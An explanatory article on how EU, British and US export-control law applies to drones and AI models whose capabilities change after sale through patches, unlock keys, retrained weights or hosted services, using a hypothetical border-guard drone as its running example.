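# Export controls on systems whose capabilities can change by software update after sale

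## How export control works and what can change after a sale

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Governments use them to keep weapons, and civilian products with military uses, away from buyers they distrust. These laws mostly describe an item by what it can do when it leaves the country. This works well for a machine tool or a steel tube, which does much the same thing in its tenth year as in its first. It works less well for drones, guided weapons, computer chips and AI models, because their makers can often change their capabilities remotely, long after the sale. People disagree about whether the law covers these later changes, and about whether it is good that suppliers can make them.

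In a hypothetical but fairly ordinary case, a company in the European Union sells surveillance drones to the border guard of a country outside it. Each drone carries a thermal camera, which forms pictures from heat and so works at night, and a small computer running an AI model that recognises vehicles and can tell a car from a lorry. The camera could film at full speed, but its built-in software limits it to a few frames a second because the border guard bought the cheaper version. The company applied for an export licence, and officials granted it after assessing the drone and the customer.

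### Four ways the drone can change

The mildest change is a bug fix, which corrects errors so that the drone works as intended, without adding functions. For example, the company might send a patch because the drone loses its radio link in heavy rain or has a security flaw that an outsider could exploit. In practice, correcting an error can also add capability. A patch that stops the model from missing vehicles in the rain lets the border guard use the drone in weather where it was previously unreliable.

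The company could also sell the border guard a key, a short string of characters that lifts the cap on the camera. The border guard already has all the hardware and software, so only the key crosses the border. It is a few dozen bytes long and useless on any other machine, but it lets the drone's camera perform much better.

A new or retrained model can change more than that. The drone recognises objects using model weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, and the company can replace them by sending a file. The same drone might then tell an ambulance from an armoured personnel carrier, or pick out one type of air-defence launcher. The border guard may not need the company for this. If it holds the weights, it can train the model further on its own pictures without anything crossing a border.

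Alternatively, the company can run the model on its own computers, as a hosted service, instead of on the drone. The drone sends pictures and gets labels back, and the customer never receives the software. The company can improve the model every week without shipping anything, and it can end the border guard's access in an afternoon.

### Licences, lists and end-use controls

An export licence, which EU law calls an authorisation, is a government's permission to export. The main EU law on this is *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), which covers dual-use items, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. Its basic licence allows one exporter to send one or more items to one end-user. According to EUR-Lex's official plain-language summary, *Dual use export controls*, national authorities issue this licence for up to two years, and the applicant must name the end-user, the country and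 the intended use. The drone may well fly for ten years, so most of its updates will probably arrive after the licence expires.

Officials seem to approve exports far more often than they refuse them, though approvals are reported by value and refusals by number of transactions. EU states authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use exports in 2024, about 3% of all goods sold outside the EU, and refused 487 transactions, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026).

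Which items need a licence depends first on a control list, an official catalogue of goods, software and technology. The EU's list is Annex I of the regulation, which has ten categories. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) puts the number of items on it at more than 1,800. Many entries use thresholds. Suppose one entry covers every thermal camera that films above a certain frame rate. The border guard's camera films below that rate when delivered and above it once someone enters the key. Officials could reasonably classify it as either a slow camera or a fast camera with its speed locked.

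Governments move the thresholds as technology ages. The *Implementation Progress Report 2025* from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, records that in 2025 the states behind the main international list raised the energy density above which rechargeable battery cells are controlled. A cell between the old and new thresholds could come off the list without being modified. Lists can easily accommodate a change in the threshold, but in the drone's case the item changes instead.

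Within each category, the European Union lists equipment, software and technology under different letters (A, D and E). Software means programs. Technology means the information someone needs to develop, make or use an item, such as drawings, process settings or an engineer's explanations. A phone call can be an export of technology if the caller describes the technology. So a patch for the drone is software, and instructions for retraining its model are technology. The model's weights don't fit neatly under either definition, because they are a table of numbers that does nothing until a program loads it, and nobody can read a design out of them.

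Under Article 2 of the regulation, sending software or technology electronically to someone outside the EU's customs territory is an export, and so is making it available there in electronic form. So when the company sends the border guard a new model, it exports a second time, and it needs a second permission if the model is on the list. If the company hosts the model instead, the customer sends pictures and receives labels, and it is hard to say whether the company has made any software "available" to it. The United States has addressed remote use by controlling hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts chip exports to certain overseas data centres that sell remote computing power.

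Control lists miss some items, so governments also use end-use controls, or catch-all controls, which require a licence for unlisted items because of who will use them or for what. Article 4 of the EU regulation covers three uses: those connected with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles that carry them, military end-use in a country under an arms embargo, and use as parts for illegally exported military equipment. The licence requirement applies once the authorities have told the exporter about such a use. An exporter who already knows of one must notify the authorities and wait for a decision.

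The military end-use rule in Article 4 is narrower than it sounds. It covers building an item into listed military equipment, or using it to develop, make or maintain such equipment. A border guard that loads an unlisted model onto a dual-use drone and uses it to watch a frontier does not obviously do any of those things, even in a country under embargo (though separate sanctions laws may well forbid the sale). The rule also applies only to items that an exporter proposes to send. If the company learns in the third year that the border guard has lent the drones to the army, the rule does not reach the drones already exported, but what the company has learned counts when it wants to send something else. Each later patch, key or model therefore gives officials another chance to review the customer, if they hear about it.

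EU law also controls technical assistance, which includes repairs, maintenance, training and advice, whether given in person or over a network. Assistance with a listed item needs an authorisation if the authorities have told the provider that the item is or may be intended for one of the uses in Article 4. An engineer who logs in from Lyon to tune the drone's camera could come under this rule even without sending the customer any software.

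### The regimes behind the lists

Most of the entries on these lists come out of informal international groups called export control regimes. Two of them matter for the drone.

The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use items. It succeeded COCOM, a body of Western states and their allies that restricted sales to communist countries from 1950 to 1994. Wassenaar was founded by 33 states and now has 42 members, according to *General Debate Statement* by Molnár (2026), the head of its secretariat. The members include the United States, Japan, India, Ukraine, Russia and every EU state except Cyprus. China, Israel and Iran, all of which export drones, are not members. The Arrangement keeps a munitions list in 22 categories and a separate dual-use list. Which list a drone belongs on depends mainly on whether its maker designed or modified it for military use.

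The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) aims to limit the spread of missiles, rockets, unmanned aircraft and related technology, mainly out of concern about weapons of mass destruction. It classifies drones largely by range and payload. Eighteen EU states are members, and nine more have been trying to join for years.

Neither group rests on a treaty. *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, describes a voluntary association with no formal means of enforcing compliance. The controls get their legal force from domestic law. The EU regulation requires a licence to export anything in Annex I and applies in all 27 member states, but national offices decide on the applications. Britain has kept its own amended copy of the older EU regulation and changes it by statutory instrument. An item "controlled under Wassenaar" is therefore one that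 42 governments have agreed to write into their own laws, each at its own pace.

### Russia's veto and the EU's answer

The Wassenaar states meet in plenary once a year, usually in December, and decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a new entry. Russia is a member, which has mattered a great deal since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* attributes the failure to agree on several additions to a Russian veto. Small updates and clarifications still get through, but the members could not agree on a set of controls for newer technologies, including quantum computers. The MTCR is in worse shape. Its members could not agree on a chair and held no plenary in 2025.

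Governments began to list the blocked items on their own. According to WorldECR, more than half of the EU's states adopted national controls on top of Annex I, and the Commission worried about "forum shopping", in which a company moves an item to an EU state that does not control it and exports it from there. The Commission could not solve this with an EU list independent of the regimes, because Article 17 of the regulation lets it amend Annex I only in line with commitments that the member states have accepted in the regimes or under treaties.

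On 23 May 2025 the EU member states told the Commission that all of them had accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control additional items. On that basis the Commission adopted a new Annex I on 8 September, as it explains in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025* (2025). The additions included quantum computers, equipment for making and testing semiconductors, advanced computing chips, high-temperature coatings, 3D-printing machines and peptide synthesisers. After a two-month period for objections, the list appeared in the Official Journal on 14 November 2025 and took effect the next day.

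This removes Russia from the decision, but the procedure still required all 27 governments to agree, so any one of them could presumably have stopped it. It also does not restrict suppliers outside those countries. The additions are mostly hardware and materials, so they affect the chip inside a drone more directly than the model that runs on it.

### Where the lists stand

At their December 2025 plenary, the Wassenaar states revised their control list entries on lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, seabed survey equipment and a few other items. They also removed some temperature sensors and underwater viewing systems that they no longer considered militarily significant. The chair's summary, the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), does not mention AI models or updates after sale. Those lists were still current at the end of November 2026,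 according to the Arrangement's *Control Lists* web page. The next plenary was due in December 2026.

An EU regulation reflecting the regimes' 2025 decisions took effect on 20 November 2026, according to *Check your material master* (2026), a guide for exporters from the trade-software company AEB. The regulation again went further than the regimes had, with extra commitments from the member states on chipmaking and computing, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). That article does not include the MTCR among the three regimes whose 2025 decisions the update follows. The missile entries in the previous year's EU update came from an MTCR annex of March 2024, according to the official change note, *Summary of amendments to Annex 1 in November 2025* (2025). The British government laid its own amending regulations before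 Parliament on 3 November 2026, to take effect on 1 December, according to Mr. Sanctions' copy of the official *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026).

A change that 42 governments agreed on in early December 2025, such as one on cameras, became EU law almost a year later. This pace is normal. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) records six revisions of the EU's control list in a little over four years. A company that retrains its vehicle-recognition model every month would have sent the border guard eleven new versions between the agreement and the day the revised list took effect.

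### Four views

Some hold that the existing rules already cover changes made after a sale, because a patch, key or model file sent abroad is itself an export and needs a licence whenever it meets a list entry or an end-use control. Others hold that later changes fall outside the rules, because officials assess a product as it is on one day, and some of the largest changes involve sending nothing listed across a border, or nothing at all. Some see the supplier's continuing control over updates as useful leverage over the buyer's conduct long after the licensed export. Others, including many buyers, see it as a backdoor through which a foreign company or its government can weaken or switch off equipment that the buyer owns.

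## The view that existing rules already cover updates

This view starts from the fact that the law has no separate category for updates. A file sent abroad is an export like any other, even if the same customer bought something similar last year. So when the drone company sends the border guard a file in the third year, it has to check whether a list entry describes the file, who will use it and for what, just as it did for the drone. On this view, a drone that improves after sale is not a special problem, because the rules apply to whatever delivers the improvement.

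The view that existing rules already cover updates has some substance, because the control lists cover more than finished machines. Several entries describe software or keys that raise the performance of a machine the customer already owns, and the general exemption for after-sales software is fairly narrow.

### The exemption for after-sales software

Without an exemption, the company would need a licence for almost every patch. Entry 9A012 of the UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025), which reproduces the Wassenaar entries, covers drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight and stay in the air for an hour or more, or for between half an hour and an hour if they can take off and fly stably in gusts of 46.3 km/h. Entry 9D004.e covers software "specially designed or modified for the operation of" these drones. If the border guard's drone can fly for two hours, the list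 covers its flight software and every later version.

The exemption comes from Wassenaar's General Software Note. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) reproduces the note, which overrides every software entry in Categories 1 to 9 of the EU list. It exempts software in the public domain and software that anyone can buy at retail and install without much help. It also exempts the "minimum necessary" object code (the form of a program that a computer runs, not the source code that programmers edit) for installing, operating, maintaining or repairing an item whose export the authorities have approved. The EU's 2025 revision left the note unchanged, according to the official *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821*.

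"Minimum necessary" means that the company can freely send only what the drone needs to do the job for which officials licensed it. "Object code" means that the company can't use the exemption to send source code so that the border guard can do its own repairs. The exemption requires that officials authorised the drone's export, but it doesn't require that the licence still be running. On a plain reading, the company can send a patch in the seventh year as freely as in the first.

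The same condition also catches some updates to products that never needed a licence. The General Technology Note, which deals with technical information, exempts what the customer needs to maintain goods that are "not controlled or whose export has been authorised". The software note omits "not controlled". Suppose the company also sells a cheaper drone that flies for 55 minutes and cannot take off in a strong wind. It is not on the list, so nobody authorised its export. If an update to the battery management extends its flight to 65 minutes, the new software operates a drone that now fits 9A012, and the company has no earlier authorisation to point to. Its lawyers might reply that the software was designed for an unlisted drone, but the wording favours the view that an update needs a licence if it carries a product over a threshold.

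The exemption for after-sales software does not cover "information security" software, which is mostly encryption. The company therefore cannot use it for a patch to the drone's encrypted radio link and has to turn to the separate encryption rules, which have their own exemptions. This is awkward because it adds paperwork to security patches, which are often the most urgent kind.

Existing rules may not restrict updates that are freely available to the public. A maker of hobby drones that posts new flight software on a public website, for anyone to download and pass on, can probably rely on the public-domain exemption, however capable the software is. End-use controls still apply in principle, but a company that publishes a file for everyone has no particular end-user to check. Those who think the rules already cover updates have to accept that they do so much better for specialised equipment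 than for mass-market products.

### American rules for patches and keys

US regulations address updates more explicitly than the EU's do. License Exception TSU, a standing permission for certain classes of exports, covers updates by name. According to *Technology and software—unrestricted (TSU)* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, an exporter may send updates without a licence if they are limited to correcting errors and the original software was exported lawfully. The updates may go only to "the same consignee", meaning the customer who received the original, and they "may not enhance the functional capacities of the original software".

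An update that adds functions loses the exception's standing permission, but it is not illegal and does not always need a licence. The exporter has to check whether the new software is on the control list and whether the list requires a licence for the destination country. The exception is good evidence for the view that the rules cover updates, because its drafters would have had no reason to exempt bug fixes if updates in general were outside the law.

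Another paragraph of the exception covers the minimum software needed to operate equipment. The software must be in object code and go to a lawful destination, but there is no "same consignee" condition. If the border guard lawfully passed its drones to the coast guard next door, the company could probably send the coast guard a basic operating program but not a bug fix, which seems hard to justify.

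A similar rule lets an exporter send revised technical documents to a customer who already has the earlier version, but only if the revisions are "solely editorial" and the exporter has no reason to believe that the customer misused that version. A corrected page number in the drone's manual would qualify, but a new chapter on flying when someone is jamming the satellite signal would not. The rule is unusual because the customer's past conduct affects what it can receive later, whereas these rules depend mostly on the item.

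The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs American dual-use export controls, covers software keys in section 734.19 of its regulations. *U.S. Export Controls On Software License Keys* (2025), by the trade lawyers Galbraith and Weinberg, explains that a key has the same classification as whatever it unlocks. If the key unlocks hardware, it goes under the matching software entry, so a key for hardware in entry 5A992 belongs in 5D992. Even if the key is only a line of text, exporting it requires the same permission as exporting the full product. Under a related paragraph, someone who hands over passwords or similar access information, knowing that the recipient will use it to obtain controlled software without authorisation, needs the same permission as for the software itself.

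The section also applies to keys that renew an existing right of use, so exporters have to check the customer again at each renewal. Galbraith and Weinberg give the example of a customer who has since been added to the Entity List, the American list of foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. BIS adds to the list quite often. On 9 October 2025 it added 29 entries, 19 of them in China, nine in Turkey and one in the United Arab Emirates, according to the University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025). A supplier might have renewed software for one of these organisations in September without a licence, but would have needed one in November to renew the same software on the same machines.

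This is probably the best single argument for the view. The regulation covers changes in what the product can do, and it also covers a case in which only the customer's status has changed.

### Entries written with upgrades in mind

Entry 2D002, which covers software for machine tools, is the plainest example of a list entry aimed at upgrades. A machine tool cuts metal by moving the tool and the workpiece along or around several axes. Moving five axes at once lets it cut complicated curves, such as those of a turbine blade. The entry covers software that enables a device to coordinate "simultaneously more than four axes", and it applies "even when residing in an electronic device or system". If a factory abroad owns a machine that moves four axes together and the maker sends software to add a fifth, the software itself is the listed item, so nobody has to decide whether the update has made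 the machine a different one.

One of the entry's exemptions covers the minimum software an unlisted machine needs to run, if the maker exports it with the machine. An upgrade sent two years later doesn't qualify because it is exported separately. Another exemption covers software designed to operate unlisted machines. A supplier might argue that its fifth-axis upgrade qualifies because the factory's machine was unlisted when the supplier wrote the upgrade. This argument seems weak, because exempting all such upgrades would leave the entry covering very little.

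The frequency changers in entry 3A225 are an even closer match for the drone's camera. They control the speed of electric motors, including those that spin gas centrifuges to enrich uranium. A manufacturer can sell one with its performance limited by software and unlock the rest later. Entry 3D225 covers software specially designed "to enhance or release the performance" of a frequency changer so that it meets the listed characteristics. Entry 3E225 covers technology "in the form of codes or keys" that does the same. Both entries come from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the regime for nuclear exports, and the EU and Britain apply them.

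The people who write control lists have known about locked products for some time, but they seem to have dealt with them one product at a time, which counts against the view. If a general rule already covered every key, nobody would have needed 3E225, a special entry for keys to frequency changers. Thermal cameras and encryption also have their own rules about locked functions. A defender of the view can answer that such entries only clarify what was already true, much as BIS presented its rule on keys as explaining how existing controls apply. That may be right, but a company selling some other kind of locked product would have a decent argument that the drafters left it out.

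The most direct mention of updates in the control lists is an exemption. In 2013 the Wassenaar states agreed to control products that command and deliver "intrusion software", according to a BIS (2022) rule on the American version of these controls. Intrusion software is, roughly, software that gets past a device's defences to take data or change how the device runs. An ordinary update server also sends code to distant machines and changes how they run, so entry 4D004 now has a note exempting software "specially designed and limited to provide" updates or upgrades. To qualify, the update must run only with the authorisation of the receiving system's owner or administrator, and the updated software must not be intrusion software or a tool for delivering it.

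The exemption covers upgrades as well as fixes, but it applies only to the tool that delivers the update, and it exempts that tool only from 4D004. The company still has to check the content of the update against the rest of the list. A supplier that changes a customer's equipment without the customer's agreement can't use the exemption, though its update tool would need a licence only if it fit the description in 4D004.

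### Software that makes equipment military

The view that existing rules already cover updates is nearly correct for military equipment, where the rules are stricter. Entry ML21 on the Munitions List covers software specially designed or modified for the "operation or maintenance" of listed military equipment, as well as for developing or producing it. The entry therefore covers both a bug fix for a military drone and a new targeting mode. The General Software Note does not exempt these updates, because in the EU and British versions it applies only to the dual-use categories, and the British text of ML21 has no exemption of its own for after-sales software. Unless the original licence already provides for support, the manufacturer needs permission for every update.

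ML21.c is more relevant to the border guard. It covers software that enables equipment outside the Munitions List "to perform the military functions" of equipment on it, and the border guard's drone is on the dual-use list instead. Suppose the company trains a model to find air-defence launchers and pass their positions to artillery units, and sends it to the border guard. The drone's hardware is unchanged, but the software lets it do work for which armies buy military drones. The company needs a licence for the software even though it sold the drone as a civilian product.

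A cross-reference beneath ML21.c directs readers to the entries for military systems when a general-purpose computer has such software installed. An ordinary laptop can therefore become military equipment because of a program on it, and anyone who later exports it from Britain has to treat it that way. This is the closest the lists come to reclassifying a product because of an update, though it does not require the owner to get permission to keep the laptop.

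Another paragraph, ML21.d, covers any other software specially designed or modified for military use. Britain amended its version of ML21 in 2025, but the changes were editorial, according to the UK government's *NTE 2025/13 the Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025).

Nearly everything in ML21 depends on the words "specially designed or modified". A model trained to find launchers easily meets that description, but it is much harder to decide whether a general vehicle model does if it can also pick out launchers because its training pictures happened to include some.

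### How the tests apply to AI models

The entries for machine tools and frequency changers use measurable criteria, so an engineer can usually tell whether an update meets them. Most AI models have no such measure, and their classification depends on what they are for. Kolja Brockmann, a researcher at SIPRI, examined this problem in a 2026 paper on algorithms, training data and trained models.

Brockmann explains that officials may treat a model as software or as technology, and that each has its own test. Software is controlled if the list names it, or if it was specially designed or modified for the development, production or use of a listed item. An example would be software that gives the item a specific function or lets it reach a listed technical parameter. Technology must be "required" for the item's controlled performance, which is a harder test to meet. The British list defines "required"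 technology as only the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels", characteristics or functions.

Brockmann then goes through the stages of building a model. Basic learning algorithms have so many uses that they would rarely count as "required", even if the finished model were controlled. Raw training data does not enable much either, but the way people select, label and arrange it reflects their intentions. An official could learn little from a million street photographs, but if someone had outlined every armoured vehicle in them and labelled it by type, that would be good evidence of the intended use. The choice of categories for the model is similar evidence, and the trained model carries the effects of all these decisions. Many arms producers collect and label their own data or commission it, which makes the purpose easier to establish.

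This method works best on the models about which there is least doubt. Brockmann acknowledges that developers build some models and data sets for a wide range of uses and sell them off the shelf, and that these can still end up in military systems. Brockmann also says that controlling all of them would seriously disrupt AI development and ordinary trade. A border guard agency that wanted a better model might therefore avoid the controls by asking for a general-purpose one.

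The "required" test also works poorly for drones, because it needs a controlled performance level to which the model contributes. The drone entries concern endurance, wind, range and the ability to spray liquids, and set no level for recognising vehicles. A model that halves the drone's recognition mistakes is not responsible for any listed characteristic, so it is probably not controlled as technology.

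Model weights don't fit neatly under either software or technology. *Subcategory D*, Aalto University's guide for its researchers, explains that the EU regulation defines a program as a sequence of instructions, and weights contain no instructions. The definition of technology seems to fit better because it covers information in the form of "models" and "tables". The drafters almost certainly meant engineering models, though Brockmann thinks the wording could conceivably include trained AI models. The British Military List includes "algorithms" among its examples of technology, but the schedule for Britain's own dual-use controls does not. Some of the wording could support applying the rules to weights, but a customs official and a company's lawyer could rely on different parts of it.

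States apply the tests differently, and Brockmann reports that some read "specially designed or modified" more strictly than others. Many have not made clear how they apply the controls to AI. The wording seems to be part of the reason, since the British Military List defines "required" but not "specially designed". An official who looks for evidence of purpose, such as contracts and labelled data, may clear a general model that another official would stop because of what it can do. The Wassenaar states have no common authority to settle the disagreement. Governments have also not agreed which military uses of AI are dangerous enough to deserve special treatment, although they have debated autonomous weapons for years. The treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons give licensing officers much firmer guidance.

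### Equipment that should not be there

Under American law, whether an update is allowed can also depend on the equipment's history rather than on what the update contains. Section 764.2(e) of the export regulations, as published by BIS, prohibits anyone from buying, selling, storing, financing or "otherwise" servicing an item subject to those regulations, knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it. A BIS summary describes a matching general prohibition on proceeding with transactions with knowledge of a violation.

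On an ordinary reading, sending a patch is a form of servicing. Suppose a company discovers that a dealer smuggled some of its drones into an embargoed country, and the new owners request an update. The company may not send it, even if the update only repairs a radio fault and is not on any control list. The standing permission for bug fixes would not apply, because it covers only software that the exporter originally sent lawfully. If the drones report their position when they connect for updates, the company will have trouble claiming that it didn't know where they were.

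The rule applies to the item, whatever the seller's nationality. A drone made in France can be subject to the American regulations if it contains enough controlled American parts, and the French company then has to obey them. The nearest equivalent in the EU dual-use regulation seems to be the rule on technical assistance, but an earlier smuggling offence is not enough to trigger it.

### The border guard's drone under the three sets of rules

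The table shows how these rules apply to the drone's four kinds of change, assuming that the drone flies for two hours, its range is well below the main missile threshold of 300 km, officials licensed it as a dual-use item, and the country is not under embargo. In the American column, the same drone is made in the United States.

| Change | EU and Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Patch for the radio link | No licence, unless it contains encryption software | No licence if it goes to the border guard itself; encryption has separate rules |
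| Patch that helps the model in rain | Unclear | Unclear |
| Key that speeds up the thermal camera | Unclear | Licence if the camera counts as a fast one |
| New model for civilian vehicles | Licence if it helps to fly the drone; otherwise probably none | Much the same |
| New model for air-defence launchers | Licence, as military software | Licence, probably under the separate rules for arms |
| Model on the company's own servers | Unclear | Unclear |

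The patch for rain is difficult to classify because none of the texts gives a baseline for comparison. The American exception excludes anything that enhances the "functional capacities" of the original, and the EU note allows only what the drone needs for operation, maintenance or repair. The patch looks like a repair if the company sold the drone as able to recognise vehicles in all weathers, but it adds a new capability if the company advertised the drone for dry conditions. A careful company would therefore keep the technical description from its first licence application, though neither rule refers to that document.

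Machine learning makes it even harder to separate bug fixes from upgrades. A programmer can often fix a conventional program by changing a few lines. Retraining usually alters weights throughout the model, so a version that does better in rain may also do better at dusk or at telling lorries apart, and the company can't ship the correction by itself. The category of a bug fix, which American law relies on, may not mean much for such a product.

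The American rule settles less about the camera key than it seems to. A key shares the classification of what it unlocks, so the answer depends on whether the camera left the factory as a slow camera or as a fast one with its speed locked. If officials classed it as slow, the key arguably has the same status and needs no extra permission. The section may not apply at all, because it concerns keys that give users "the ability to use" hardware, and the border guard can already use its camera. The EU and Britain have no general rule on keys, so the company would have to decide whether a short string of characters is software or technology, and whether the entries for cameras cover it.

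The new models are difficult to classify mostly in the civilian case. The entry for drone software covers programs designed for the drone's "operation". A model that steers the aircraft, for example to keep a car in view, seems to be part of operating it. The exemption for minimum necessary software doesn't apply, because the drone could already fly without the model. A model that only labels pictures is probably not part of operating the drone. If the border guard retrains either model on its own computers, nothing crosses a border. Whether anything crosses a border when a model is hosted is disputed.

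The British and EU results are the same because the lists are nearly the same, with general notes that match almost word for word. The differences lie mainly in the surrounding regulations. Britain still uses its amended copy of the 2009 regulation, while the EU's 2021 regulation applies in Northern Ireland, so the same entry may apply to drone makers in Liverpool and Belfast under different laws. The American rules are more explicit about fixes, keys and diverted goods, which gives exporters more certainty but also more ways to break the law by accident.

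All three systems depend heavily on the exporter. Brockmann points out that transfers of models and training data are almost always electronic, so authorities can't see them as they would a crate at a port. Detecting violations requires specialised audits, sometimes with digital forensics, and some companies and researchers may not even realise that they are exporting. For the border guard's drone, this means that the company's own staff decide whether a new version is a fix or an enhancement. Officials normally learn of that decision only if the company applies for a licence or they audit it afterwards.

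## The view that later changes escape the rules

Those who think later changes escape the rules can accept that sending a patch or a key abroad is an export. But they argue that export law deals with transfers, and a product can become more capable without one. Even when a supplier does send something, the file may not match any entry on a control list, or officials may never learn of it.

### Changes without a second export

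An export licence permits a delivery. Once the border guard's drones have arrived, officials have no regular occasion to check what the drones can now do. Many countries require a roadworthiness test for cars every year or two, but exported drones have no equivalent. The border guard also needs no permission to own drones that have become more capable since it bought them.

This matters most for thresholds. Suppose the border guard buys the company's cheaper, unlisted drones, and a local software firm then writes a battery update that takes their flight time over the threshold. The drones now fit the list entry, but nobody has exported anything. The longer flight time would matter legally only if the drones moved again. If they contained enough American parts to come under American rules, for instance, the border guard would presumably have to classify them in their updated form before passing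 them to a neighbouring country.

A supplier can also split a capable system into deliveries that each look harmless. It might sell an unlisted drone and send a general-purpose vision model months later. The model probably needs no licence, because few such models count as "specially designed" for a listed item. Officials who would have refused the combination may never review it as a whole. An end-use control could stop the second delivery, but in the EU such controls cover only a short list of uses.

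### Software that stays on the server

The supplier can avoid sending a file by running the software itself. American officials have considered this arrangement more than once, and their answers mostly support the view that changes made this way escape the rules.

In October 2008 BIS received an enquiry about companies that rent out computing power over the internet. It replied in January 2009 that this service was not subject to the export regulations, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user. The provider therefore did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. Sending customers a program or manual that was not publicly available, to help them connect, would still be an export.

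BIS also considered who exports the results of a customer's calculations. The regulations define an exporter as a person in the United States, so a customer abroad cannot be one. BIS decided that the provider would not be the exporter either, unless it was acting as the customer's agent. Controlled data could apparently leave an American server without anyone in the transaction having to obtain a licence.

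A second enquiry concerned an online store whose customers use programs in the cloud without downloading them. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concluded that the store exports no software. Its programs included encryption products that an exporter could not freely send to government customers in most countries. BIS found no basis for requiring a licence if those customers used the programs on a server in the United States. A company could also export the software to a private firm abroad to set up such a store there, and foreign government agencies could then use the software without a further export. A foreign border guard could therefore subscribe to encryption software of this kind that it might not be allowed to buy.

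DeButts (2014) noted that this was the third opinion in a series, so it was unlikely to be one official's mistake. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, summarises the position that grew out of these opinions. Under that position, hosting software on an American server for foreign users was not an export as long as the users could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

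The difference between using and receiving software matters here. BIS's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2023), a technical correction, clarified that the rule on handing over passwords covers the release of object code as well as source code. A password that lets the border guard download a controlled program can therefore need a licence even if the border guard cannot read the code. A login that only lets the border guard use the program on the company's server presumably releases neither form.

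The opinions support the case for hosted AI less than they first appear to. Each is a letter answering one enquiry, and BIS warned in the first that different facts could lead to different obligations. The 2009 letter dealt with customers who ran their own programs and data on rented machines, whereas with a hosted AI model the supplier's program composes the answer. In 2014 BIS also allowed that there "may be export of technology" when results go back to the user. The label "lorry" is not technology in the legal sense, but a model that explains how to coat a turbine blade might well be sending some. BIS did not consider such a model in either letter.

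The letters also have no force outside BIS's own regulations. Separate American rules govern arms, and the EU regulation covers "making available" software electronically, which is broader than shipping or transmitting it. European officials might treat a hosted service as technical assistance, though they would have to argue that labelling pictures assists somebody with a listed item.

### What officials can see

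Brockmann pointed out that authorities already struggle to detect electronic transfers. Updates make this worse because a supplier may send dozens of them for each drone.

Hosted services are harder still to monitor, since even the supplier may not know how they are being used. According to the 2008 enquiry, a company renting out computing power could not see which programs its customers ran. The difficulty of monitoring has also led BIS to narrow the rules. One licence exception for computers barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the exported machines, even remotely. In a cloud, a customer's work moves between machines automatically, so nobody could tell whether an Iranian user had used one of the restricted machines. BIS called the restriction "impractical" in that setting and decided that it did not apply when nobody could tell the machines apart.

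This was a reasonable decision, as the alternative was to restrict the whole cloud because of a few machines in it. But it gives the sceptics a good example, because officials had a rule about later use, found they could not check compliance, and dropped the rule for the services where checking was hardest.

Model weights are harder to trace than access to a machine. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) pointed out that thieves can copy stolen weights and send them anywhere instantly. Officials can count missing chips, but the owner of stolen weights still has the original and may not notice the theft.

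Officials can learn more about software changes after the fact than this argument suggests. A supplier's update server usually records which machine received which version and when, and this log may be more precise than shipping papers. An auditor who obtained it could reconstruct years of changes to a border guard's fleet. But officials have to suspect something before they ask for the log, and by then the customer has had the new capability for some time.

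### The American attempt to control model weights

The most ambitious answer to these problems was the *Framework*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025. It added an entry for model weights, 4E091, to the American control list. BIS reasoned that the weights are the valuable part of a model because developers often publish its general design or others can work it out. The agency worried that advanced models could help people without expertise make chemical or biological weapons, and could support cyberattacks and military planning.

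The entry covered the weights of closed models, meaning models whose weights the developer had not published, if training had taken 10²⁶ or more operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication). According to the law firm Perkins Coie, BIS considered the amount of computation a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. The threshold avoided the "specially designed" test because officials only had to work out how much computation had gone into the model, not what the developer had intended. A general-purpose chatbot could therefore be on the list even if no one had designed it for a weapon.

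The entry also counted operations from later training, such as fine-tuning (further training of a finished model, usually on narrower material), but not from collecting and selecting training data, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. Suppose a developer trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later improved it with another 2 × 10²⁵. The total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶, which would put the new version above the threshold although the old one was below it. Most thresholds are based on what an item can do when it is exported, whereas this one was based on the total operations over the model's life.

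The measure counted total training operations, though, and a small amount of training can greatly change what a model can do. If the same developer used another 10²² operations to train the original model on missile engineering, the total would rise only to 9.001 × 10²⁵. The model would have learned the sort of thing that worries licensing officers and would still be off the list. The measure was also irrelevant to the border guard, because training a model to pick out vehicles from a drone takes a tiny fraction of 10²⁶ operations.

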